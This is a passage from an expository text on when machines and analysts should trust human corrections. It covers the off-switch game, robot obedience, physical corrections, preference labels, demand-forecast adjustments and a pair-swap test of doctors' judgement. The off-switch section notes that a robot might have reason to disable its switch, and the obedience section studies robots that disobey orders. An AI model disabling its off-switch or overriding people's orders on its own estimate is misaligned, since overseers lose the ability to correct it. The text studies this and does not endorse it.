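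A stated constraint can also be real even if it fails a check. For example, a burst pipe can close half a ward before anyone updates the bed log. When the stated reason is that one error does more harm than another, that difference doesn't vary the way the number of free beds does, so an analyst has to look for cases where the stakes differ. A doctor who worries about missed bleeds should be more willing to send home a patient who lives across the road from the hospital than one who lives two hours away.

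### The off-switch game

Hospitals can state their costs, but designers of household robots and chatbots often cannot write down everything users want. In those cases, a correction may be the best evidence of users' aims. The private information U here also includes what the person wants.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study the simplest correction, which is to turn a machine off. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount W to a person. W can be positive or negative. The person can judge it, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. The game has three steps:

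1. The robot acts at once, switches itself off, or announces the action and waits.
2. If it acts at once, the person gets W. If it switches itself off, the person gets 0.
3. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead, for a result of W, or switches it off, for a result of 0.

A person who judges perfectly will allow the action only when W is positive. Waiting therefore gives the average of W with every negative value replaced by 0, which is never lower than the result of acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of W. This holds even if it assigns a fairly high probability to the action being right, because the person will stop it only when it is wrong.

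If an action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −1, always acting gives an average of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Waiting for a perfect judge gives (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

Now let the person make the wrong choice with probability p, whichever value the action has. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so waiting gives

½ × 4(1 − p) − ½ × p = 2 − 2.5p.

| Person's error rate (p) | Waiting | Always acting |
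|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.50 |

Waiting is better only if p, the person's error rate, is below 20 percent. At 20 percent, in 100 cases, the person stops 40 of the 50 bad actions, which saves 1 each, and blocks 10 of the 50 good ones, which loses 4 each. The gain and the loss are both 40, so waiting makes no difference.

Which kind of error the person makes also matters. If they never block a good action, waiting is at least as good as always acting, no matter how many bad actions they let through. If they block every bad action but also some good ones, waiting is better as long as they block fewer than 25 percent of the good ones.

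Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, the probability that the person allows the action is

1 / (1 + exp(−W/τ)),

where a larger τ means more erratic choices. With τ = 1, a person facing the same two possibilities would block the good action only 2 percent of the time but allow the bad one 27 percent of the time. Waiting would give about 1.83, so this person is well worth consulting despite a poor record on bad actions.

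When the robot's belief about W follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's next best choice, is

σ² × S − |μ| × C.

C is the probability that the person overrules the robot. S is the average rate at which the person's probability of approval rises with W. The first term is how closely the person's choices follow W, multiplied by how much the robot has left to learn. The second term is the loss from overruling if it were unrelated to W, as when the switch is triggered by accident. If someone presses the switch at random, S is zero, just as a planner's adjustments have zero covariance with the model's error if they are noise.

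The formula also explains when a machine should ignore a correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about its task, and whether the toddler presses a big red button would have little to do with how well the car is driving.

Designers cannot solve this by making a robot extremely uncertain about what people want. The robot would then wait more readily but would be worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss would grow with the number of actions available. The game also assumes that the switch is the robot's only source of information about W. If the robot had other sources, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and the error formula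 as typically unrealistic, and solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error.

### When obedience costs value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on that estimate. If the person sometimes gives orders that go against their own preferences, the second robot can do better, but only by disobeying some orders. Always obeying is best only if the person never makes mistakes. The more erratic the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by relying on its estimate, though it also takes longer to learn.

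For example, someone orders decaffeinated coffee after dinner on 30 evenings and an espresso on the 31st. The robot might reasonably treat the espresso order as a slip and make the usual decaf. But perhaps a guest has come to dinner, and the robot's model of preferences doesn't account for guests. The espresso order is then a broken-leg case.

Milli and colleagues simulated this problem by giving robots the wrong list of features, the properties of an action that a person might care about. Robots whose lists included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right list, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose lists were missing features obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed.

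They also found that a robot can detect signs of missing features by checking for orders that make no sense under any preferences it can represent. Suppose a robot describes three actions by two features, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and scores each action by a weighted sum of the two. If the weights add up to a positive number, the third action is best, and if they add up to a negative number, the first is. No weights make the second action the single best one. If a person orders it anyway, they have either made a mistake or care about something the two features don't capture.

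One such order is weak evidence, so the robot obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the same action. If they often would not, the robot keeps obeying instead of trusting its estimate. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this rule did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and equally well otherwise.

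### Physical corrections of robots

People can correct a robot arm by pushing it. Robots used to resist these pushes, or give way and then carry on as before. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead treated each push as evidence about what the person wanted. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) developed this approach further.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, set out the method. The robot plans a path that minimises a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as the cup's height above the table. When a person pushes the arm, the robot works out how the push would change the whole path, and updates each weight by the rule

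new weight = old weight − α × (feature on the pushed path − feature on the planned path),

where α sets the speed of learning. If the push makes the path 10 centimetres lower on average, the weight on height rises by 10α, and the robot keeps the cup lower from then on.

A push on a robot's arm usually changes several things at once. Suppose a person twists the arm to set a cup upright and also lowers the arm by 3 centimetres. If the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, it learns to carry cups lower, which the person didn't intend. In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues reduced such unintended learning by updating only the feature that had changed most, but this doesn't help when the robot has no feature for what the person cares about.

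Bobu and colleagues therefore made the robot estimate how well its features explain each push. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push:

confidence = k / [2λ(actual² − smallest²)],

where k and λ are constants. If someone pushes with a force of 5 and the smallest sufficient push is 4.9, almost all the effort went into something the robot understands. If the smallest is 1, most of the effort served some other purpose, and the confidence is about 24 times lower. The robot converts this figure into a probability that its features explain the correction, and updates its weights less when the probability is low.

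In the main experiment, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When the feature was missing, the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that trusted every push. The two methods did not differ significantly when the feature was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding them or completing the task. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction the robot can't explain prevents it from learning something wrong but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

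The researchers told participants what to correct, so they knew which corrections the robot's features could explain. Outside a laboratory, low confidence could mean that the robot lacks the person's aim, that the person pushed clumsily, or that the robot describes a known aim badly. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to show the arm how to keep a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's formula added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so its best path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. The gradual movements therefore looked like poor attempts at the task, although the robot identified the right aim once it had all 12 demonstrations.

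A robot can also be highly confident and wrong. In another test, people moved the cup to keep it away from their bodies, an aim the robot could not represent. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot concluded from one of these, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Bobu and colleagues warn that this error becomes more likely as a robot can represent more aims, since one of them will fit almost any single correction. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to include too many features rather than too few. Extra features make a robot more obedient, but they also make it harder to notice when the robot has attributed a correction to the wrong aim.

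More corrections help only if they vary in ways that distinguish between possible objectives. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers how successive pushes on a robot relate to one another instead of treating each one separately. But if a cup always stands next to a laptop, a hundred pushes away from the pair will not show which object the person cares about.

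Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable. If the person moves the laptop and leaves the cup, the laptop must be the object that matters. In simulated tests, none of the four learning methods could tell the laptop from the cup when the corrections moved the robot. When the corrections moved the laptop, one method learned approximately the right region to avoid, two learned a region that was too wide, and one failed. Ngui and colleagues produced all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would choose such helpful ones.

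### Edits and preference labels

An edit to a language model's answer is ambiguous in the same way a push is. Suppose a reviewer edits an answer about a tenancy agreement by correcting the notice period from one month to two, cutting a paragraph and removing a cheerful greeting. A developer who uses the result as training data knows only that the reviewer preferred the new version. If most edited answers are also shorter, the model may learn to be brief rather than to get notice periods right.

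A preference label contains even less, because the reviewer just picks the better of two answers. Developers often use such labels to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. A standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the same curve as in the off-switch game, with the difference in scores in place of W. It treats disagreement as noise that increases as the answers get closer in quality. But reviewers may disagree because they want different things, or agree because they share a taste unrelated to correctness.

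Agreement rates cannot distinguish between these explanations. The table shows three invented groups of reviewers who compare a correct answer, A, with a longer but incorrect one, B.

| Group | Two reviewers agree | One reviewer repeats the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| All want A, but 20% of labels are random slips | 68% | 68% |
| 80% always want A and 20% always want B | 68% | 100% |
| All choose B because it is longer | 100% | 100% |

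The first two groups have the same rate of agreement because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 in both. The developer can separate inconsistency from stable differences in taste by asking the same reviewers again, after long enough for them to forget their first answers. Asking again won't expose the third group, whose labels look perfect. To detect that group, the developer needs to ask questions with checkable answers, such as the legal notice period, and measure how often reviewers prefer a false answer.

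To measure how much reviewers prefer a style, a developer can change one thing at a time, as Ngui and colleagues did with the laptop. If two answers make the same claims at different lengths, and reviewers still choose the longer one, they are responding to length. Some readers do want more explanation, so this isn't necessarily an error. But a developer who mistakes this preference about presentation for a judgment about accuracy will train the model to write longer answers while thinking this makes the answers more accurate.

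Edits that enforce constraints cause a similar confusion. A reviewer might delete a correct sentence about suing a landlord because the company has decided not to give legal advice. Without the reason, the edit looks the same as the removal of a false statement, and the model may learn to avoid a true claim even in products where the policy doesn't apply. If the reviewer records the policy next to the edit, the developer can limit the correction to cases the policy covers and drop it when the policy changes.

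## Comparing adjusted and unadjusted forecasts with outcomes

To check its planners' adjustments against outcomes, the soup firm needs the model's forecast, the final forecast and the outcome for every product and month. Many firms lose the model's forecast because their software overwrites it when the planner types in a new figure.

### Forecast value added

A firm that has the unadjusted forecast, the adjusted forecast and the outcome can calculate the error of each forecast and subtract one error from the other. Demand planners call the difference forecast value added (FVA). According to *20 Years of FVA* (Gilliland, 2023), its purpose is to find waste, meaning steps in a forecasting process that fail to improve accuracy or reduce bias.

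*FVA A Reality Check* (2013) gives a typical report. It includes a naive forecast, usually the last observed figure, to show whether the model itself is worth using.

| Step | Average percentage error | Value added over naive forecast | Value added over model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 50% | | |
| Model's forecast | 40% | 10 points | |
| Final forecast | 42% | 8 points | −2 points |

Here the model improves on the naive forecast, and the planners' adjustments make the result slightly worse. A firm that compared the final forecast only with the naive one would credit its planners with an 8-point improvement that came from the model.

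The firm should record both forecasts the same length of time before the sale, since a planner who adjusts a week beforehand has information that wasn't available when the model ran two months earlier. It should also keep the forecasts that planners left unchanged, to measure how accurate the model is in those cases.

### Choosing the error measure

Firms usually express errors as percentages of actual sales so that they can average large and small products together. This can reverse the verdict.

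| | Sales | Model's forecast | Final forecast | Model's error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato soup | 1,000 | 800 | 950 | 20% | 5% |
| Oxtail soup | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20% | 60% |

The planner raised the average percentage error from 20 to 32.5 percent, but cut the total miss from 202 cases to 56.

Percentage errors also favour low forecasts. If sales cannot fall below zero, a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100 percent, while the percentage error of one that is too high has no limit. Suppose sales are equally likely to be 50 or 150 and the model always forecasts 100. Its average percentage error is 67 percent. A planner who cuts every forecast to 50 halves this to 33 percent without adding any information, but doubles the mean squared error from 2,500 to 5,000.

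One outlier can outweigh many small improvements in the average error. If nine adjustments each reduce the error by 3 points and a tenth increases it by 60, the average error rises by 3.3 points, although the typical adjustment helped. Analysts often report the median error as well, because a few extreme cases hardly move it. But for the same reason, the median barely reflects the worst forecasts, which a firm still pays for when it has to throw away a warehouse of soup. The best measure is an error in units or money that roughly follows what a miss costs, chosen before anyone sees the results.

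### Regressing the model's error on the adjustment

Forecast value added only tests whether the firm should accept adjustments in full. To find out whether a smaller share would help, an analyst can estimate β by fitting a straight line to past cases:

e = α + βa + remaining error.

Suppose the soup firm gets α = 5 and β = 0.4. When the model forecasts 100 and the planner enters 130, the best guess from this line is 100 + 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 117.

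| Result | Likely meaning | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| β near 1 | Adjustments are about the right size | Accept them in full |
| β between 0 and 1 | They contain information, but are too large or noisy | Apply that share of each |
| β near 0 | No straight-line relation with the model's error | Use the model's forecast, after checking the main kinds of adjustment separately |
| β above 1 | Planners are too cautious | Enlarge the adjustments |
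| β below 0 | Adjustments tend to go the wrong way | Use the model's forecast and find out why |
| α not 0 | The model misses in one direction even without an adjustment | Correct the model |

Fitting separate lines for increases and decreases makes sense because a single slope of 0.7 could be the average of useless increases and excellent decreases. Products with large sales will also dominate the fit unless the analyst first divides each figure by the usual variation in that product's sales.

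The firm should then test the line on later cases. Splitting the records at random makes the test too easy, because some weeks of a promotion end up in the fitting data and others in the test data. Splitting by date also shows whether the relation still holds when planners, products and the model change.

### Encompassing tests

A closely related test, which economists call an encompassing test, puts both forecasts into one equation:

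Y = c + w₁m + w₂h + remaining error.

If w₂ is zero, the final forecast adds no information about sales beyond a linear correction of the model's forecast. The model's forecast then encompasses the final one. If w₁ is zero and w₂ is not, the final forecast already contains all the useful information in the model's, and the firm can use the final forecast alone. If both weights are positive, a combination of the two should beat either forecast.

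Since h = m + a, the same equation can be written with the adjustment in it:

Y = c + (w₁ + w₂)m + w₂a + remaining error.

w₂ is the slope on the adjustment. Unlike in the error regression, w₁ and w₂ don't have to add up to 1, so a planner gets no credit for shrinking a model's overly extreme forecasts. The analyst can also add recorded inputs, such as last month's sales, to the regression. If w₂ then falls to zero, the planner was probably reacting to figures the firm already had.

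An encompassing test needs a lot of data. When adjustments are small, m and h are nearly equal, and the equation can't reliably separate their contributions. The test also detects only straight-line relations, so it would miss the information from the planner whose +5 meant high sales at the seaside and low sales in the city.

### Four supply-chain companies

The best-known audit of this kind is the working paper *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). It covers 66,068 cases with a model forecast, a final forecast and an outcome, across 1,536 products.

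| Company | Forecasts | Records | Products | Share adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | Monthly | 5,165 | 213 | 63% |
| Food | Monthly | 2,360 | 296 | 92% |
| Household products | Monthly | 2,803 | 244 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | Weekly | 12,400 | 191 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | Weekly | 43,340 | 592 | 8% |

In each company, software produced a forecast from past sales, and staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales generally met to agree the final figure. They used promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and news about customers. All the forecasters interviewed named accuracy as an objective. The researchers studied only forecasts made one period ahead and left out products with very low sales.

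The results differ sharply between increases and decreases. The averages below exclude the most extreme 2 percent of errors.

| Adjustments | Number | Average error: model → final | Median error: model → final | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, increases | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, decreases | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
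| Retailer, increases | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, decreases | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

Decreases reduced both the average and the median error. The retailer's increases made both much worse, and about half of them were in the wrong direction. Whether the manufacturers' increases helped depends on the measure, since they raised the average error by 10.5 points but lowered the median by 2.6. A minority of very bad adjustments caused most of the harm. When the manufacturers raised a forecast that was already too high, the error grew by 44 points on average, but it fell by 16 when they adjusted in the right direction and didn't go far enough.

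Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) conclude in the journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, that adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four companies. This is consistent with these figures. When increases and decreases are weighted by how many there were of each, the average error fell from about 37 to 34 percent at the manufacturers and rose from about 36 to 49 percent at the retailer.

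Size mattered too. The working paper split adjustments at the median size within each company and direction.

| Adjustments | Right direction: smaller half | Right direction: larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, increases | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, decreases | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, increases | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, decreases | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and colleagues interpret a large adjustment as a sign of reliable information, since forecasters who doubt a rumour will adjust less. That is plausible, though the study had no direct measure of reliability. Larger adjustments were also more likely to overshoot. The planners often knew that something would happen but exaggerated its effect.

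If some increases were right about the event but wrong about the month, a wrong-way change should seldom follow another. But at the manufacturers, 33 percent of the adjustments made just after a wrong-way change were also wrong-way, which is about the usual rate. Among increases, the figure was 43 percent.

Part of the gap between upward and downward adjustments may come from using percentage errors, which weigh forecasts that are too high more heavily. But this doesn't affect the count of adjustments in the wrong direction or the paper's regressions, which predict sales from the model's forecast and the adjustment. The table gives the slope on the adjustment, first controlling only for the model's forecast and then also for the previous period's sales and forecast error.

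| Adjustments | Slope with the model's forecast | Slope with recent sales and error added |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, increases | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Manufacturers, decreases | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Retailer, increases | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Retailer, decreases | 0.62 | 0.37 |

For the manufacturers' decreases, the weights work out at about 0.99 on the final forecast and 0.01 on the model's, so the model's forecast added almost nothing to the final one. For their increases, the weights were about 0.45 and 0.54. Those increases contained information but were roughly twice as large as they should have been, which is why accepting them in full hurt accuracy so much. Even the retailer's increases, which look worthless in the error comparison, contained some information, since their slope was well above zero.

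All four slopes stayed positive after the researchers added recent sales, so the adjustments were more than a reaction to the latest figures. But much of the retailer's apparent insight was such a reaction, since its slope for decreases dropped from 0.62 to 0.37. The retailer's software forecast poorly. When planners lowered its forecasts, they improved them a lot, but their final figures still had an average error of 28.5 percent, while repeating last week's sales would have given 24.5 percent. This comparison slightly favours repeating last week's sales, because planners had only a provisional figure for that week.

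The regressions have weaknesses. They include only two recorded inputs, and a better model could also use the season, the price and the effects of past promotions. They have no intercept, so when every adjustment in a group is positive, the slope partly measures whether planners picked the right products to raise, not only whether bigger increases went with bigger errors. One promotion can affect dozens of products at once, so the 4,013 increases are weaker evidence than 4,013 separate events would be. The researchers also removed outliers before fitting the equations. This is standard practice, but a person with news should do the most good or the most harm in the rarest and largest events.

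The researchers fitted their equations to roughly the first 80 percent of each company's records and tested them on the rest. These are the average percentage errors in the later period.

| Adjustments | Model alone | Full adjustment | Half the adjustment | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, increases | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, decreases | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
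| Retailer, increases | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, decreases | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Blattberg and Hoch's equal weighting, in the third column of errors, did better than the full adjustment for increases and worse for decreases, as the slopes would suggest. The fitted weights did best overall. For the manufacturers' increases, however, their average error was no better than that of the model alone, though their median error was lower, at 18.9 percent compared with 21.0. At the retailer, the fitted equations also scaled down the model's own forecast, so some of the gain in the last column could have been achieved without the planners. The fair comparison would be with a rescaled model forecast that left out the adjustment.

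The paper also tested cancelling the smaller half of all adjustments. In the later period, this raised the manufacturers' average error for both increases and decreases, although the journal version reports that small adjustments often damaged accuracy and OTexts advises against them. Many small decreases were in the right direction but too small. Avoiding small adjustments might still be sensible because it frees planners' time.

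Some of the upward bias seems to reflect how much forecasters want to stock rather than how much they expect to sell. Fildes and colleagues found that the retailer's staff often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) studies this confusion in an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. A service level is a target for how reliably a firm should have a product in stock. It should affect how much the firm orders but not the forecast. Participants tended to forecast too much when the target was high and a promotion was coming. When forecasts are compared with sales, this counts as an error, even if the firm wanted the extra stock.

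Nobody could check the forecasters' reasons for their adjustments. Three of the four companies' systems had a space for notes, but forecasters filled it in so haphazardly that they could not use the notes to explain their past adjustments.

### What prompts adjustments across six studies

Those four companies could be unusual, so Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled public data from six studies, about 147,000 forecasts, and analysed them all the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Adjustments that raised the forecast were again more likely to make it worse, while those that lowered it typically helped, especially when they were large.

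The results behind the average differ widely across data sets. Fahimnia and colleagues quote an earlier version of the analysis, in which the figure for improved accuracy ranged from 16.5 to 84.4 percent. A firm can therefore learn very little from the average about whether its own planners help.

Adjustments that help just over half the time are somewhat better than random ones. If a planner picked the direction of every change at random, half the changes would go the wrong way and increase the error, and some of the others would go the right way but overshoot so far that they also increased it. Random changes therefore help less than half the time, at least when the firm measures errors in units. This suggests that the adjustments were related to the models' errors, though the reason may have been no more than a habit that corrected a bad model.

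The 2025 analysis found only weak evidence that forecasters' adjustments made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. The forecasters seemed to respond to irrelevant cues, or to cues of little use for predicting future sales. The earlier version names three, all of which forecasting software typically displays: the current model forecast, the previous forecast error and the previous adjustment. One adjustment tended to lead to another, mostly in the same direction, and the displayed figures had more influence on adjustments than the factors affecting demand that were missing from the recorded data.

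This is strong evidence that planners adjusted out of habit, but weaker evidence that they had no information the model lacked. None of the six data sets recorded the reasons for the adjustments, so the researchers had to infer the influence of outside information from what the recorded figures did not explain. A two-month promotion would also produce two similar adjustments in a row. Removing bias from the adjusted forecasts improved them, so the adjustments may also have contained useful information.

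### Economic forecasters

Economists have long adjusted forecasts from models of the national economy before publishing them. Fildes and colleagues cite studies by McNees (1990), Turner (1990) and Donihue (1993) as substantial evidence that experts can make these forecasts more accurate when they allow for special events and changes the model leaves out.

That result is more favourable than the one for demand planners, and there are reasons to expect the difference. An economist may spend days on a few figures, while a planner may have hundreds of products to get through in a morning. News about the economy, such as a tax rise that takes effect in April, is often public and easy to confirm. A model may also be easier to improve when the economy has changed since the period it was built on. In that case, part of what the economist adds is a correction that a newer model could make by itself.

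Evidence is also scarcer, because ten years of quarterly forecasts provide only 40 outcomes for each variable. With so few, a correlation of 0.3 between the adjustment and the model's error could easily be due to chance, and a single recession can determine which forecasts appear more accurate. Statistical agencies also revise figures such as national income for years, so the analyst has to choose which version to use as Y. These three studies, all more than 30 years old, show that informed people could improve on the models of their day, but the margin over current models may be different.

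### Is it luck?

Conor Doherty's *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (2024) is the most thorough published critique of the method. Doherty works for Lokad, which sells supply-chain optimisation and recommends automated forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as do consultants who teach the method.

Doherty's main complaint is that forecast value added can't show that an adjustment worked for the reason the person had in mind. If a marketing manager raises the forecast for apples because of a new slogan and sales rise, they might have risen for other reasons. He concludes that there are only lucky and unlucky changes, however long the firm collects data.

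The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. One success could be luck, but a long run of successes on new data is very unlikely to be, even if the planner's explanation is wrong every time. Doherty himself discusses an example in which a forecast agreed by committee did worse than the alternative in 11 of 13 weeks. If each week were a fair coin toss, a result at least that bad would happen about 1 percent of the time. A good record doesn't show the source of the success, which might be the slogan, an unrelated phone call or a habit that corrects the model. To find the source, the firm has to record the reason for each adjustment at the time and compare the cases with the same reason.

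Doherty also points to the M5 competition, in which entrants forecast sales at Walmart. All 50 of the best methods used machine learning, and the winner was a student with little forecasting experience. This is a good reason to buy a better model, but much weaker evidence about adjustments, because the entrants worked from historical data, without outside information such as news from suppliers.

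He is more convincing about incentives. If managers reward departments for value added, people may adjust forecasts just to be seen contributing. But *FVA A Reality Check* describes a company where the opposite happened. Its salespeople had been making frivolous changes because the process required a change, and they made fewer after the company challenged them to beat the computer's forecasts.

The journal Foresight printed five replies alongside the article, including *Using FVA the Right Way* by de Kok (2024) and one by Baker (2024), who called the method the gold standard for collaborative forecasting, although he had acknowledged in 2023 that it has weaknesses. Baker made his case at more length in a debate Lokad hosted with its chief executive, Joannes Vermorel. He would never accept a number from sales or marketing without an explanation. He asks what they are assuming, whether the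 model already includes their information and what would have to be true for the forecast to be accurate, then checks the assumptions the following month. If an input keeps proving useful, he tries to automate it.

Vermorel agreed that sales and marketing staff know valuable things, but he wants them to tell the person who builds the model instead of changing its output afterwards. The two sides are closer than the debate's format suggested. Vermorel's approach is clearly better for a promotion that happens every spring, because the model can then use the information for every product. But if there was a warehouse fire this morning, someone will probably have to change the forecast by hand.

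### Averages, profit and sales that follow the forecast

An unweighted average can hide a few valuable adjustments. Suppose 95 changes each cost the soup firm £10 and five each save it £1,000. Only 5 percent of the changes helped, but the 100 changes together saved £4,050. The firm should therefore weight each case by what is at stake, and report results separately for promotions, strikes and other reasons. It has to choose these groups before looking at the outcomes, because anyone can find a profitable set of adjustments by searching afterwards.

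Planners do not choose at random which forecasts to change, or by how much. Comparing the model's forecast m with the adjusted forecast h on the same case is still fair, since both are compared with the same sales. But the result may not hold for other cases. For example, large decreases may work well because planners make them only after confirming that a customer has cancelled an order. If a firm told planners to make more large decreases, the extra ones would not be based on cancelled orders.

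A more accurate forecast may also be worth nothing if it leads to the same decision, and Vermorel gives the example of a minimum order quantity. If the soup firm can only produce in batches of 50, it will make 150 cases whether the forecast is 105 or 145. Baker replied with a survey of eight consumer goods companies, which estimated that a 1 percent reduction in forecast error was worth $1.7 million per billion dollars of revenue from less over-forecasting, and about $1 million from less under-forecasting. Those figures are averages across whole businesses, so they can't show what one planner's changes are worth. The firm can estimate that by working out how much it would have produced under the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts, then comparing the cost of leftover stock and lost sales.

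That calculation requires data on how much customers wanted to buy, which sales records may not show. Suppose customers want 120 cases and the model forecasts 120, but the planner cuts the forecast to 80. The firm makes 80 cases and sells all of them. Measured against sales, the planner's forecast is perfect and the model's is off by 40, even though the model predicted demand correctly and the planner's cut left a third of it unmet. An increase can also look more accurate than it was if the firm makes more soup and then discounts it until it sells.

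This could partly explain why downward adjustments did well in the demand-planning studies, though spare stock would limit the effect. A firm can reduce the problem by recording orders it could not fill and separately analysing the weeks when shelves ran empty. If the forecast changes what customers buy, better records won't be enough, and the firm will need to ignore some adjustments at random to learn what would have happened without them.

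## Testing whether people can tell apart cases the model treats alike

In the demand-planning studies, the analyst decides how the recorded inputs enter the regression, and a poor choice can make a planner's skillful use of the records look like outside knowledge. Comparing cases with identical records avoids this problem. Suppose two patients with stomach bleeding have the same pulse, blood pressure and other entries on a form. Any score that uses only the form must rate them equally. If doctors admit one patient and send the other home in many such pairs, and the one they admit usually turns out to be sicker, they know something that isn't on the form.

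Ranking a single pair correctly is weak evidence that someone can tell the cases apart, because a random guess would be right half the time. They would have to do better than chance over many pairs.

### Swapping answers within pairs

Alur and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test, called ExpertTest, in their 2023 paper. Applied to emergency doctors, it has five steps:

1. Find the two patients whose recorded features are most alike and set them aside as a pair. Repeat with the remaining patients until there are L pairs.
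2. Calculate the loss of the doctors' real decisions, such as the number of wrong ones.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that the patient the doctors admitted counts as sent home and the other as admitted.
4. Calculate the loss again for the shuffled data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do better than the real decisions, with a coin toss to settle each tie.

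If the decisions contain no information about the outcome beyond the recorded features, two patients who match on those features could just as easily have received each other's decisions. The real data are then equivalent to one more random shuffle, so they should rank among the best 5 percent only about 5 percent of the time. The analyst doesn't need to model how doctors decide or how patients become ill.

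The test also works for numerical forecasts. Suppose two months have identical recorded inputs, sales of Y₁ and Y₂, and planner's forecasts of h₁ and h₂. Swapping the forecasts raises the total squared error by

2(Y₁ − Y₂)(h₁ − h₂).

If sales were 125 and 105 and the planner forecast 130 and 100, the total squared error is 50 before the swap and 1,250 after it, an increase of 2 × 20 × 30 = 1,200. A planner who forecast 230 and 200, 100 higher in each month, would have been far less accurate, but the swap would still add 1,200, so a constant bias does not affect the result. Swapping the adjustments instead of the final forecasts gives the same result, because the model's output is the same in both months.

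The formula also shows that a person can get a high p-value and still have information to add. When the planner added 5 cases at every shop for a school holiday, the change signalled high sales at the seaside and low sales in the city. Swaps would raise the error in seaside pairs and lower it in city pairs, and the two effects would roughly cancel. Someone who reliably ranks pairs the wrong way round would also get a high p-value, although a firm could profit by doing the opposite of what they say.

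### The smallest run by hand

When decisions and outcomes are both yes or no, most swaps don't change the number of wrong decisions. If the doctors admitted both patients, the two decisions are already the same, and if both patients had the same outcome, a swap can only change which decision was wrong. The number changes only when the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and exactly one of the two had a bad outcome.

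Alur and colleagues' smallest published run had 100 pairs, six of them of this kind. In five of the six, the doctors had admitted the right patient, so a swap would add two errors. In the sixth, they had admitted the wrong one, so a swap would remove two. Tossing a coin for each of the six pairs gives 64 equally likely results.

| Which of the six pairs the coins swap | Results out of 64 | Errors compared with the real decisions |
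|---|---|---|
| Only the pair the doctors got wrong | 1 | Fewer |
| None | 1 | Same |
| The wrong pair and one of the five right ones | 5 | Same |
| Any other combination | 57 | More |

Of the 64 possible results, one beats the doctors and six tie with them. Ties are broken at random, so on average half of them count, and the p-value is (1 + 3)/64, or 0.0625. The paper reports 0.061 because it used 1,000 random shuffles instead of working out every combination. Counting all the ties against the doctors would give 7/64, or about 0.11. Six useful pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

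### Doctors and bleeding patients

The full study covered 3,617 patients who came to one of three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel between 2014 and 2018. The researchers matched them on the nine coarse inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford score. About 42 percent of the patients had a bad outcome, defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital with bleeding within 30 days of being sent home.

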